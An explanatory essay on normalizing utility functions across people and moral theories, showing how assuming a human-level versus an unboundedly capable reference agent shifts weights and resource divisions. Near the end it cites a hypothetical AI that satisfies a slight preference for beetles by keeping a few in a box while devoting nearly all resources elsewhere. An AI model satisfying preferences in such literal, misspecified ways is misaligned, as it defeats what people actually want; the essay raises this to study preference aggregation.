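# How the Assumed Capability of the Reference Agent Changes Comparisons Between Value Systems

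## Why value systems need a common scale, and how normalization supplies one

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better. It can represent one person's preferences or a whole moral theory, and the term "value system" covers both. Utility functions share no common unit, so anyone who wants to add value systems together, whether to choose a policy for many citizens or to act sensibly while unsure which ethical theory is right, has to normalize them first. Normalization means rescaling utility functions so that the size of a difference in one can be compared with the size of a difference in another. Many methods base the unit on the best and worst outcomes that some agent, called the reference agent, could bring about. The reference agent may have the powers of a real human being, or it may be able to bring about any physically possible outcome, and this choice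 changes how much weight each value system gets.

### Utility has no built-in unit

The numbers in a utility function come from choices between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry uses a traveller who likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok more and Cardiff most, and who is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok therefore sits three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The utilities 0, 3/4 and 1 record that fact. So do 1, 4 and 5, which come from multiplying the first set by 4 and adding 1. In general, if u represents someone's preferences, then so does

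u′ = a·u + b, for any b and any positive a.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that preferences obeying a few axioms of consistency always have a utility function of this kind, and that it is unique except for shifting and rescaling. Rescaling changes the absolute size of differences but preserves their ratios, so Bangkok stays three quarters of the way up.

The arbitrary scale of a utility function becomes a problem only when we compare people. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) consider Alice, who has a preference between coffee and tea, and Bob, who has a preference between beer and vodka. If the utility difference between the two drinks is 2 for Alice and 1 for Bob, her preference looks twice as important as his. But if we multiply Bob's whole function by 10, his difference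 becomes five times hers, even though none of his choices would change. We therefore need to fix a common unit before we can meaningfully say that Alice's preference is twice as important as Bob's.

A utilitarian sum requires people's utilities to share a unit but not a zero point, a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry calls unit comparability. Adding a constant to Bob's utility function raises the total for every option by the same amount, so it cannot change which option ranks highest, but multiplying his function by a positive constant can. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet a short list of mild conditions. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility persists when individuals report utilities instead of rankings, as long as nobody can compare one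 person's units with another's.

John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if society's preferences obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and respect unanimous agreement, social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. But his theorem doesn't determine the weights, as Peitler and Schlag point out in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2024). Normalization is one way to set them.

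### One person, two moral theories

The same problem arises for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. They might score each option by multiplying each theory's rating of it by their credence (degree of belief) in that theory and adding the results, then choose the option with the highest total. Philosophers call this maximizing expected choice-worthiness, where choice-worthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option. It requires the theories' ratings to share a unit. Otherwise, as Carr remarks in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, the sum is like averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius.

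Average utilitarianism ranks worlds by the mean wellbeing of the people in them, and total utilitarianism ranks them by the sum. Suppose an act would halve average wellbeing and quadruple the population. The average view forbids the act, but the total view requires it because the sum doubles. Neither theory contains any information about whether the loss on the average view is larger than the gain on the total view.

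One natural way to put average and total utilitarianism on a common scale is to equate their units in a world with one inhabitant, where the mean and the sum are the same number. Suppose eight billion people have an average wellbeing of 10 and are offered a change that would halve the average and quadruple the population. The average would fall by 5 and the total would rise by 80 billion. With these units, a person should accept the offer if their credence in total utilitarianism exceeds about one in 16 billion.

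Suppose instead that the two theories agree about worlds of 10^100 people. This divides every number in the total view by 10^100, so the gain of 80 billion shrinks to 8 × 10^−90 while the loss stays at 5. Even a tiny credence in the average view is then enough to justify refusing. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that both matchings are partisan, because nearly every real decision about population follows total utilitarianism under one and average utilitarianism under the other. Greaves and Ord showed in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that as the number of lives at stake grows, expected-value reasoning systematically favours the total view, even for someone who thinks that view improbable. It likewise favours critical-level views, which count a new life as a gain only when its wellbeing exceeds some threshold.

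Two theories can agree on a comparison without that agreement fixing a single exchange rate between their units. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) shows this with utilitarianism and prioritarianism, the view that gains matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Both hold that saving two identical lives is twice as good as saving one, but if saving a given life is treated as equally good on both theories, the exchange rate depends on the person's age. Suppose the prioritarian takes the square root of each person's lifetime wellbeing, counted in years lived, and a drug gives nine more years to someone who has lived 16. The utilitarian counts a gain of 9 and the prioritarian a gain of √25 − √16 = 1, so the exchange rate is nine to one. For someone who has lived 64 years, the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, about 0.54, and the rate is between 16 and 17 to one.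 (The book rounds the gain to 0.5 and gets 18.)

### The recipe

Normalization derives a unit from the overall shape of each utility function, rather than from a case on which the theories agree.

1. Choose an option set, meaning the actions, policies or outcomes over which to measure each function.
2. Compute some statistic s of each utility function over that set, such as the distance from its lowest value to its highest.
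3. Divide each function by its own statistic.
4. Multiply by a weight: the credence in a theory, or the number of people who hold the preferences.
5. Add the results and choose the option with the highest total.

In symbols, the recipe maximizes

U(x) = w₁·u₁(x)/s(u₁) + w₂·u₂(x)/s(u₂) + …

Dividing u₁ by s(u₁) cancels the arbitrary unit, because multiplying u₁ by 10 also multiplies s(u₁) by 10 and leaves the quotient unchanged. If a value system is indifferent among all the options, its statistic is zero and the division is undefined, but that system can be left out without affecting the choice.

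Cotton-Barratt and colleagues justify treating equal statistics as fair treatment by appealing to a principle of equal say, on which theories with equal credence should have equal influence on what a person does. They imagine someone who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and puts the remaining credence in a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. If both views put the same value on a life, the second view prevails almost every time, and the person may not lie even to save billions. Andrew Sepielli objected that we owe fairness to people, not theories, and that if a decision is low-stakes according to a theory, the calculation should treat it that way. MacAskill and colleagues grant the objection wherever there is a fact about how two theories compare. Where there is none, they reply, the claim that the stakes are higher for one theory than for another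 has no content either, and a neutral convention is the best anyone can do. The reply seems right as far as it goes, though it makes normalization a rule for making decisions rather than a discovery about value.

Normalization, the first step of the recipe, can change which alternative wins. Peitler and Schlag illustrate this with a case from the economist David Pearce, in which five kindergarten children face two alternatives. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Each child's worst available alternative is scored 0 and the best 1. If x and y are the only options, one extra toy counts as much for each of the four as life does for the fifth, and x wins by 4 to 1. If the set also includes alternatives in which one of the other children dies, death scores 0 on every child's scale, the 1,001st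 toy adds very little to the scores of the four, and y wins, even though no child's preferences have changed. Peitler and Schlag prove that both scalings can be derived from Arrow's two independence conditions. If one condition is kept and the other relaxed, the only acceptable rule sets the worst alternative to 0 and the best to 1, and which condition is kept determines whether the scale covers only the feasible alternatives or all possible ones.

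In moral uncertainty, the corresponding choice is between narrow normalization, done separately for each decision, and broad normalization, done once across all the decisions a person might face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour broad normalization because it lets a choice about telling a lie carry high stakes for a Kantian and low stakes for a utilitarian. Narrow normalization gives both theories equal stakes in every decision. It can also recommend A over B, B over C and C over A in three successive choices. Its advantage is that people can apply it, whereas broad normalization requires knowing where an option lies in the distribution of everything they might ever do, which hardly anyone knows.

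### Three statistics

Write max u, min u and mean u for the highest, lowest and average value of u over the option set. The three methods that matter most divide by these quantities:

- Range normalization: s(u) = max u − min u.
- Mean-max normalization: s(u) = max u − mean u.
- Variance normalization: s(u) = √V(u), where V(u) is the average of (u(x) − mean u)² over all options x.

The third normalization divides each function by its standard deviation, the square root of its variance, so that every function has a variance of 1. Dividing by the variance itself would not do this, because doubling a function quadruples its variance.

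Range normalization is the oldest of the three. Economists call it the zero-one rule and the resulting sum relative utilitarianism, and Ted Lockhart applied it to moral uncertainty in 2000. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) notes a practical advantage, which is that nobody can overshadow the others by reporting enormous utilities. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on these methods with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, describes the range in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* as the gap between perfect utopia and perfect dystopia. He found mean-max more appealing there because it measures what an agent achieves by moving from a random policy to the best one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer variance, which uses every option and so depends less on the two extremes. Unlike the range, both the mean and the variance require a rule for how heavily each option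 counts.

An invented example shows how much the three can differ. Two people with utility functions u and v choose among five options. Each person has a weight of 1, and each option counts equally in the averages.

| Option | u | v | Total, range | Total, mean-max | Total, variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.96 | 2.34 |
| B | 55 | 5 | 1.05 | 1.88 | 2.70 |
| C | 90 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.93 | 2.39 |
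| D | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 2.82 |
| E | 0 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.85 |

Adding the raw numbers gives A the highest total only because u happens to use larger numbers. If v were written in units a hundred times smaller, its numbers would be a hundred times larger and D would have the highest total. The choice is the compromise B under range normalization, A under mean-max normalization, and D under variance normalization.

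The methods pick different options because they set different exchange rates between u and v. The ranges are 100 and 10, so range normalization trades one unit of v for ten of u. The averages are 49 and 3.8, which leaves mean-max gaps of 51 and 6.2 and a rate of about 8.2. This rate is lower because u's average is closer to its maximum, relative to its range, so mean-max normalization gives u more weight than range normalization does. The standard deviations are about 42.7 and 3.5, which gives a rate of about 12. This rate is higher because variance normalization shrinks functions whose values are widely scattered, and most of u's values lie near its extremes while v's bunch lower down. A wins when a unit of v is worth less than 9 units of u, B wins between 9 and 11, and D wins above 11, so mean-max normalization picks A, range normalization picks B, and variance normalization picks D.

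### The shapes of values

Value systems also differ in what they do with more. Let r be the amount of resources (money, land, energy, matter) devoted to a value. A linear value has the form

u(r) = r,

up to a choice of unit: every further unit of resources adds the same utility. Total utilitarianism comes close, if twice the resources can support twice as many equally happy lives. A value with diminishing returns might follow

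u(r) = √r,

the curve that the prioritarian applied to years of life. Going from 0 to 100 units of resources adds 10, and going from 100 to 200 adds only about 4. This function still grows without limit. A bounded value does not. One example is

u(r) = r/(r + k),

which gets halfway to its ceiling of 1 when r equals k and never passes it. Someone who wants a safe home, good company and a long life may have preferences of roughly this kind, since past a certain point more resources buy hardly any more of what they care about.

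All three statistics therefore depend on how large r can become within the option set, which depends on who is assumed to be choosing. In January 2019, on the forum LessWrong, Armstrong sketched how an AI system might combine one person's conflicting preferences into a single utility function. He proposed range normalization, which rescales each preference so that the difference in its expected utility between the best and worst policies for that preference is 1. Wei Dai, another writer on the forum, asked whether the "best policy" was one that a human could realistically carry out or an unboundedly optimal one.

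## How the reference agent changes the weights and the decision

Armstrong's first answer was that either kind of policy would work. Dai replied with an example in which they give very different results. Let u be total hedonic utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure minus suffering. An agent of unlimited capability maximizing u would take over the universe and turn all of it into hedonium, a hypothetical form of matter that produces as much pleasure as possible. If the agent were minimizing u, it would turn the universe into dolorium, which produces as much suffering as possible. Dai then imagined a human who receives one eight-billionth of the universe and converts only that. The gap between this person's best and worst outcomes is 8 billion times smaller than the gap for the unlimited agent.

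When a value has strongly diminishing returns, the first share of resources achieves much of what any amount could, so taking over the universe is not such a large improvement. Dai guessed that for such a value the gap might be only 2 or 100 times larger for the unboundedly capable agent. Armstrong agreed that he had been wrong to treat the two reference agents as interchangeable.

### The range ratio

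Under range normalization, a value with credence or headcount w has a weight of w/R in the sum, where R is its best-to-worst gap. The range ratio, written ρ, is the gap for the unboundedly capable agent divided by the gap for the human-realistic one. It follows that

w/R(unbounded) = (w/R(human)) / ρ.

Moving from the human-realistic agent to the unbounded one therefore divides each value's weight by that value's range ratio. If all the ratios were equal, every weight would shrink by the same factor and no decision would change. In Dai's example, however, the linear value's weight falls by a factor of 8 billion and the other's by a factor of 2 or 100, so the linear value's weight relative to the other's falls by a factor of 4 billion (8×10⁹/2) or 80 million (8×10⁹/100).

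Changing a value's scale affects a decision in the same way as changing the credence in that value. A commenter on Armstrong's post *When Goodharting is optimal* pointed out that multiplying a function by a constant leads to the same choice as multiplying its probability by that constant and then adjusting the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose someone is evenly divided between Dai's two values and switches from the human-realistic scale to the unbounded one. With a range ratio of 100 for the diminishing value, this person will act like someone who kept the human-realistic scale but whose credence in utilitarianism dropped from one half to about one in 80 million.

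Dai gave no formula for the diminishing value. The calculations from here on are original and use specific curves in the example. One share means one eight-billionth of all resources, and for now the worst outcome for a value is that it gets no resources.

| Value | Utility of x shares | Gap with one share | Gap with 8×10⁹ shares | Range ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x | 1 | 8×10⁹ | 8×10⁹ |
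| Square root | √x | 1 | 89,443 | about 89,000 |
| Bounded, halfway at 99 shares | x/(x + 99) | 0.01 | 1.00 | about 100 |
| Logarithmic | ln(1 + x) | 0.693 | 22.8 | about 33 |
| Capped at two shares | x up to 2, then constant | 1 | 2 | 2 |

"Diminishing returns" thus covers ratios from 2 to many thousands. The logarithm falls within Dai's guesses although it has no ceiling, and the square root lies far outside them. For the bounded curve x/(x + k), the ratio is close to 1 + k when k is small compared with the total. Dai's figures of 2 and 100 correspond to people who would be halfway to complete satisfaction with one share of the universe and with 99 shares, respectively. But if k were as large as the total, the ratio would be about 4 billion. That value would count as almost linear despite its ceiling, because the curve hardly bends within the resources that exist. The ratio therefore depends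 on where the curve bends relative to what the two agents control.

### How large the gap between the agents is

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars, and supposed that an average star could sustain 10¹⁰ biological humans. One share, an eight-billionth of the supercluster, is then 1,250 stars, which could sustain more than 12 trillion people and is far more than anyone alive controls. Suppose instead that the human-realistic agent has enough resources to support ten lives. Bostrom's total of 10²³ people then gives the linear value a range ratio of 10²². The logarithmic ratio, with x now counted in units of this person's resources, rises only from 33 to 73, and a value capped at two units still has a ratio of 2. The choice between the two agents therefore matters more when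 the human who sets the scale has fewer resources.

People can also affect very large outcomes by slightly changing their probability. Bostrom argued that for a utilitarian who wants to maximize the expected number of worthwhile lives, cutting the risk of a permanent catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by more than 10 million years. Armstrong's version of range normalization measures expected utility, so it counts this kind of influence. Consider a person who owns nothing but can raise by one in 8 billion the chance that all resources go to a given value. Under a linear value, that added chance is worth exactly as much as one certain share. Under the logarithmic value, it is worth 22.8/(8×10⁹), about 3 billionths, while a certain share is worth 0.69. If people's only influence were small chances of this kind, all equally probable, every value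 would have the same range ratio and the choice of reference agent would change nothing. The ratios differ because people can also secure small amounts for certain, such as a home or an income, and these make up nearly all of a logarithmic value's human-realistic range.

The unbounded range also depends on how a value behaves at scales that no one has experienced. Bostrom observed that material resources today add less and less to a person's wellbeing once basic needs are met, and that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means. But he added that advanced technology might turn resources into longer lives and greatly expanded minds, and that it is far from clear that their benefits must decline sharply. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how good the long-run future might be, likewise suggests that great wealth could shift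 people's attention to the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly. Some people who seem easy to satisfy on an ordinary income might have roughly linear preferences if they were very rich.

A small linear component is enough to change the range ratio. Suppose we add one millionth of a unit of utility per share to the logarithmic value, which makes it ln(1 + x) + x/10⁶. With one share, the addition is about 0.0001% of the total. With 8 billion shares, it adds 8,000 units to the logarithm's 23. The range ratio rises from 33 to about 11,600, and the value's weight on the unbounded scale falls by a factor of about 350. Someone who uses the unbounded scale therefore has to know people's preferences at cosmic scale to within a millionth of a unit per share, a precision that neither people's choices nor their introspection could provide.

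### The bad end of the scale

Range normalization measures from the worst achievable outcome, and a universe of dolorium is much worse than an empty one. This doesn't change the ratio for hedonic utilitarianism, because the values of the best and worst outcomes scale by the same factor. The gap between them is 2 with one share and 16 billion with all the shares.

Values need not be symmetrical in this way. Someone's utility might rise by ln(1 + x) when x shares go to good things and fall by x when x shares go to bad ones. This person gets diminishing returns from a comfortable life but is as troubled by the billionth suffering creature as by the first. With one share, the gap is 0.69 + 1 = 1.69. With all resources, it is 22.8 + 8×10⁹. The range ratio is about 4.7×10⁹, more than half that of a fully linear value, even though the gains diminish as fast as those of the logarithmic value, whose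 ratio is 33.

Views of this shape are not unusual. Forethought discusses moral views on which goodness has an upper limit but badness has no comparable limit, and notes that some bad things may take fewer resources to create than any goods that would compensate for them. Dai's figures of 2 and 100 fit values that level off in both directions. When setting weights, the values of someone who would be content with a modest life but hates cruelty wherever it happens belong with the linear values.

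### Dividing resources between a linear and a logarithmic value

Weights matter through the decisions they lead to. Suppose someone has T shares to divide between a linear value u = x and a logarithmic value v = ln(1 + y), where x and y are the shares that go to each. The two values have equal credence, and both scales start from zero resources. The task is to choose x and y, with x + y = T, to maximize

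x/s(u) + ln(1 + y)/s(v).

A little more y adds utility at the rate 1/[(1 + y)·s(v)]. The same amount taken from x costs 1/s(u). The best division is where the two rates are equal, which gives

1 + y = s(u)/s(v).

On the human-realistic scale, s(u) = 1 and s(v) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693, so 1 + y ≈ 1.44 and v gets 0.44 of one share. On the unbounded scale, s(u) = 8×10⁹ and s(v) ≈ 22.8, so 1 + y is about 351 million and v gets about 351 million shares.

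T does not appear in the equation, so the reference agent fixes an absolute number of shares for v, and everything beyond that number goes to u. If there are fewer shares than that, v gets all of them. The outcome therefore depends on how the reference agent's power compares with that of the agent who actually divides the resources.

| Shares to divide | Scale | Part going to v | u, as a percentage of its maximum | v, as a percentage of its maximum |
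|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×10⁹ | Human-realistic | 0.44 of one share (5.5×10⁻¹¹ of the total) | almost 100% | 1.6% |
| 8×10⁹ | Unbounded | 4.4% | 95.6% | 86% |
| 1 | Human-realistic | 44% | 56% | 53% |
| 1 | Unbounded | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The maximum in the last two columns is what the value would reach if it received all the resources being divided. In the two middle rows, where the scale fits the agent who acts, both values get more than half of their maximum. In the top row, an agent who controls the universe uses a scale built for an individual, and the logarithmic value gets less than half of what one person would receive under equal division. In the bottom row, a person with one share uses a scale built for the whole universe, and the linear value gets nothing, because even the last bit of that share is worth about 175 million times more to v than to u in normalized terms. The lopsided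 results come from a mismatch between the reference agent and the agent who acts, not from either scale by itself.

The slopes of the two functions explain why a matching scale helps. With such a scale, both normalized functions rise from 0 to 1 over exactly the stock being divided. The linear function u rises at a constant rate, while the logarithmic function v rises faster at first and more slowly later. The first unit of resources is therefore worth more to v and the last is worth more to u, so the best division lies in between. A scale set for a much weaker agent moves the point where the slopes are equal so close to zero that v gets almost nothing. A scale set for a much stronger agent moves that point beyond the end of the stock, so v gets everything.

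The same calculation for a square-root value gives y = R/4, where R is the number of shares the reference agent controls. When the scale matches the resources being divided, v gets a quarter of them, whether there is one share or 8 billion. The linear value then reaches 75% of its maximum and the square-root value reaches 50%. On the human-realistic scale, an agent dividing the universe would again give v a fraction of one share.

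Even with a matching scale, one value can receive most of the resources. Suppose one value's utility rises linearly up to 90% of all resources and then stays flat, while another's rises linearly throughout. The first value's normalized slope is 1/0.9, slightly steeper than the second's, so the first receives the full 90% and the second receives 10%. Matching gives good results for both values when one of them gets most of its utility from a modest share of the resources.

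Credences can in principle offset a mismatch, but only if they are extreme. An agent who divides all 8 billion shares using the human-realistic scale would give the logarithmic value 4.4% of them only if its credence in that value were about 243 million times its credence in the linear one. That number is the quotient of the two range ratios, 8×10⁹ and 32.9. The result changes gradually between the two extremes. If the reference agent controls a million shares and the acting agent controls them all, the logarithmic value gets about 72,000 shares and reaches 49% of its maximum, so the choice of human used to set a human-realistic scale also matters.

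The logarithmic value can lose most of what the unbounded scale gave it if bad outcomes count toward the scale. Suppose v has the linear losses described earlier and both values are measured from their worst achievable outcomes. On the unbounded scale, s(u) is 16 billion and s(v) is about 8 billion, so 1 + y = 2 and v gets one share out of 8 billion, compared with 351 million before. On the human-realistic scale, it gets 0.18 of a share. Yet v is almost completely satisfied by its own normalized measure in both cases, because nearly all of its scale lies between a universe full of suffering and one without it, and neither division creates any suffering. That might be little comfort to someone who holds v and hoped for a good life as well as the absence of horrors.

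These results all come from adding normalized utilities; bargaining solutions, which do not add them, can divide the same stock differently.

### Why two linear values give all-or-nothing results

Suppose that both values are linear and compete for the same stock, with credence p in u and 1 − p in v. If both scales start from zero resources, moving one share from v to u changes the normalized sum by

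p/R − (1 − p)/R.

This amount is the same for every share. If p is above one half, every move towards u is an improvement, so u gets everything, and if p is below one half, v gets everything. At exactly one half, all divisions tie. Because R appears in both terms, it doesn't affect which is larger, so the choice between a human-realistic and an unbounded agent cannot affect the outcome.

The bad end can shift the tipping point, though all resources still go to one side. Suppose one share of bad things lowers utility by ten units under v but by only one under u. With one share, the gap is 11 for v and 2 for u. Resources then go to v only if credence in v is more than 5.5 times credence in u, which means above about 85%.

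Armstrong examined this kind of result in *When Goodharting is optimal*. Goodharting means optimizing a proxy for a goal so hard that the proxy no longer tracks the goal. In his example, a robot moves along a row of squares and is unsure which of two reward functions is correct. One gives a point for every turn on the left square, and the other gives a point for every turn on the right square. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1% to the left function and 49.9% to the right one. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever, which seems to favor the left function too heavily given such a small difference in probability.

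Armstrong argued that the policy is less unfair than it looks. Someone who cared only about the right square, but did not yet know which function the robot would find more probable, would agree in advance to a rule that follows the more probable one, because each function has an equal chance of being favoured and alternating between the squares wastes turns in the middle. This argument requires that the two functions are equally easy to satisfy. When they are not, a robot that maximizes the weighted sum puts its effort into the easy one. Armstrong proposed normalizing the functions, and wrote that the standard methods remove this problem entirely, though they introduce small distortions of their own. The resource calculation above shows that this claim is too strong. When 8 billion shares are divided between a linear and a logarithmic function, both normalized on a scale set for one share,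 the linear function still gets almost everything.

He then gave the two reward functions mild diminishing returns. After n turns on a square, the next turn there earns 1/(ln n + 1) points instead of 1. The decline is so slow that the function is almost linear, but the reward per turn still approaches zero, so staying on one square eventually earns less than going back to the other. Armstrong also added a discount rate, which makes later rewards count for less, to ensure that a best policy exists. The robot then returns to both squares infinitely often, however unequal the two probabilities are, as long as neither is zero.

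"Infinitely often" can still mean very rarely. If the left function has a probability of 99%, the robot should not leave the left square until another turn there is worth less than a first turn on the right. This happens after about 4×10⁴² turns, when 0.99/(ln n + 1) falls below 0.01. Diminishing returns soften all-or-nothing results to a useful degree only if the curve bends noticeably within the resources or time available. The same bending gives a value a small range ratio.

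A graph of what two values can jointly achieve shows the difference. With u on one axis and v on the other, the boundary marks where neither can gain without a loss to the other. For two linear values that share a stock, the boundary is a straight line, and a weighted sum is highest at one end. If either value has diminishing returns, the boundary bulges outwards and the best point can lie in the middle. The commenter who treated a change of scale as a change of credence also observed that, with a straight boundary, normalization can only move the credence at which the choice flips from one extreme to the other. With a boundary that bulges outwards, it takes strong beliefs to justify an extreme policy.

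Two linear values also need not produce an all-or-nothing result if one use of resources serves both. Armstrong added squares to the robot's world, one of which earns 0.7 points per turn under the left function and 0.5 under the right. At the original probabilities, this shared square is worth 0.501 × 0.7 + 0.499 × 0.5 = 0.600 points per turn and the pure left square is worth 0.501, so the robot settles on the shared square. Forethought suggests that hedonists and people who care mainly about wisdom might similarly agree to create beings that are both very blissful and very wise. But it considers such hybrids unlikely if each view is linear in resources and favors a highly specific use of them, because a mixed product would score far below the best product on either view.

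Armstrong argued that people are uneasy about Goodharting because they know their own values have diminishing returns, while the models they study are linear. For example, a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is no substitute for one with both. He recommended building diminishing returns explicitly into any process that learns human preferences. A commenter replied that the curve's exact shape may be hard to infer, and that averaging over several candidate curves will probably let the slowest to diminish dominate. The answer in the thread was to renormalize the candidate curves too.

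Whether renormalizing works here again depends on the reference agent. Suppose the candidates are √x and ln(1 + x), both scaled to equal 1 at one share. At 8 billion shares, the square root is about 89,000 and the logarithm about 33, so the square root makes up almost all of their average. If both are instead scaled to equal 1 at 8 billion shares, neither dominates there. But at one share the square root is then about 0.00001 and the logarithm about 0.03, so the logarithm dominates decisions about small amounts.

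### Values that are cheap to satisfy

The all-or-nothing problem is mildest when one of the values needs very little. Forethought describes a future in which most people want a familiar, common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. The first group could have the Milky Way and the second all the other accessible galaxies. Each group would consider the result close to the best possible, and Forethought suggests that they could reach it by trade even if one group was much smaller.

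Range normalization can produce a similar division without any trade if the scale fits the agent who acts. For example, 8 billion shares could be divided between a linear value and the bounded value v = y/(y + 1), which reaches half its ceiling with one share. On the unbounded scale, the best division satisfies (1 + y)² = 8×10⁹, so v gets about 89,000 shares. This brings v to 99.999% of its ceiling and lowers the linear value by about 0.001% of its maximum. On the human-realistic scale, the condition is (1 + y)² = 2, so v gets 0.41 of a share and reaches 29% of its ceiling, although raising it to 99% would take only 99 shares, about one part in 80 million of the total.

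Diminishing returns alone do not mean that a value can be almost fully satisfied with few resources. The logarithmic value reaches half its maximum with 0.001% of all resources and 90% with about a tenth of them, but 99% requires about four fifths. A person with logarithmic preferences can be made very well off while taking little from everyone else, but would still have reason to ask for much more.

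Similar reasoning appears in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020), which considers digital minds that might have superhumanly strong claims to resources. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* describes a compromise that both humans and such minds might accept, in which the digital minds get the vast majority of resources and humans keep some. A world with digital minds would produce far more than a world without them, so a small fraction of its output could still be a large amount for humans.

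For a small share of resources to satisfy a value, the value must also not depend on what happens with the rest. Someone who wants a good life in one galaxy and does not mind what fills the others can get nearly everything they want from a small allocation, but someone who objects to suffering anywhere cannot if the linear value's use of the other galaxies involves suffering. The curve must also correctly describe what people want. Another commenter in the 2019 exchange imagined an AI system with a slight preference for not wiping out all beetles, and other preferences that are linear in resources. The system would keep a few beetles in a little box and use almost everything else for whatever it would have made anyway. This satisfies the preference as written, but if the person behind it wanted living forests with beetles in them, the curve levelled off far too early, and the preference took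 few resources to satisfy because of that mistake.

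## Variance and other measures of spread

Range normalization uses only the best and worst options, so one extreme option can set a value's scale even if hardly anyone will ever be able to choose it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object that it ignores everything between these extremes. In their example, Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% credence in a bounded form of utilitarianism. The best outcome on the utilitarian view is ten billion happy lives, and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to the door, and Sophie can save her family by lying.

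The absolutist theory treats nearly all options as either permitted or forbidden, so a lie is worse than a permitted option by the theory's full range of value. Range normalization sets that range equal to the full utilitarian range of 20 billion lives. Sophie therefore may not lie, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%. If her family has four members, saving them accounts for 4 of the 20 billion lives, so lying is right only if her credence in absolutism is below about one in five billion.

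The problem comes partly from the reference agent, who can affect ten billion lives, which nobody in Sophie's position can do. Suppose the scale instead covered the options of someone who could save or ruin at most 150 lives, a range of 300. Telling the lie would then gain 0.99 × 4/300, about 0.013, and lose 0.01, so Sophie should tell it. The gain and loss are equal at a range of 396 lives, and above that she should not lie. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues replace the range with the variance rather than changing the reference agent.

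### How much each option counts

*Moral Uncertainty* shows with two theories and four options why variance needs a rule for how much each option counts.

| Option | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 22 |

Both theories have a mean of 10 and a variance of 54. Suppose the decision-maker notices that there are two morally equivalent ways of doing D. Counting five options instead of four leaves both ranges at 18 but raises the first theory's variance to 59.2 and the second's to 66.2. After renormalization, the second theory has about 5% less weight relative to the first than before, although nothing morally relevant has changed.

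The remedy is a measure over the options, which gives every set of options a non-negative size. The whole set has size 1, and the sizes of sets that don't overlap add up. In the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill explains that drinking tea tomorrow takes up more of the space of possibilities than drinking tea with the left hand at 3pm tomorrow. If A, B, C and D each have size 1/4, the two versions of D share D's 1/4, and both variances remain 54.

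Voting theory has a similar problem. The Borda rule scores an alternative by how many others each voter ranks below it, so it is very sensitive to the addition of near copies of an existing alternative. *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice* (Nehring, 2018) also puts weights on the alternatives, but makes them depend on the voters' preferences.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues base their measure on the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the probabilities the person would assign to options before considering any evidence. They avoid current beliefs because these change as the person learns and decides, which would change the scale too. If rationality leaves prior probabilities open, the measure is simply a psychological fact about the person, but if rationality constrains priors, it also constrains the measure.

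People may have different priors, so it is unclear whose measure to use when combining their preferences. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues answer that this difficulty isn't special to variance. When people disagree about probabilities, no coherent social preference can always respect their unanimous preferences, so anyone who adds up preferences already has to settle on one set of probabilities.

A person's knowledge that they are an ordinary human with an ordinary income is evidence, so the fundamental prior excludes it. The prior must therefore give some probability to options that only a vastly more powerful agent would have. Variance normalization still depends on the choice between a human-realistic and an unboundedly capable reference agent, which becomes a choice about how much measure to give those options.

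A measure does help with theories that have no best or worst option. Under total utilitarianism, adding another happy person always improves a world, so the theory's range is infinite if resources are unlimited. *Moral Uncertainty* notes that the variance can still be finite if the measure of extreme options falls off quickly enough. For a linear value, this means roughly that the measure of options reaching at least x shares must fall faster than 1/x².

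### Equal say as distance from indifference

The case for variance starts from the principle of equal say. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make the idea of equal influence precise in two ways.

Their geometric argument begins with a theory that is indifferent between all options, and so has no influence on any choice. They propose to measure any other theory's influence by its distance from indifference. Every theory can be pictured as starting at indifference, with the same limit on how far apart its ratings of the options can move.

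With two options, A and B, each theory can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its ratings of A and B. Indifferent theories, which rate A and B equally, lie on the diagonal. For a theory that rates A at −4 and B at 1, the nearest point on the diagonal is (−1.5, −1.5), about 3.54 away. For one that rates them at 3 and 4, the nearest point is (3.5, 3.5), about 0.71 away. The first theory therefore has five times as much influence on the choice between A and B, and treating the two equally means scaling the first down or the second up until the distances match.

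The same construction works with n equally weighted options in n-dimensional space. The nearest indifferent theory gives every option the mean rating, and the distance to it is

√[(u₁ − mean u)² + … + (uₙ − mean u)²] = √n × standard deviation of u.

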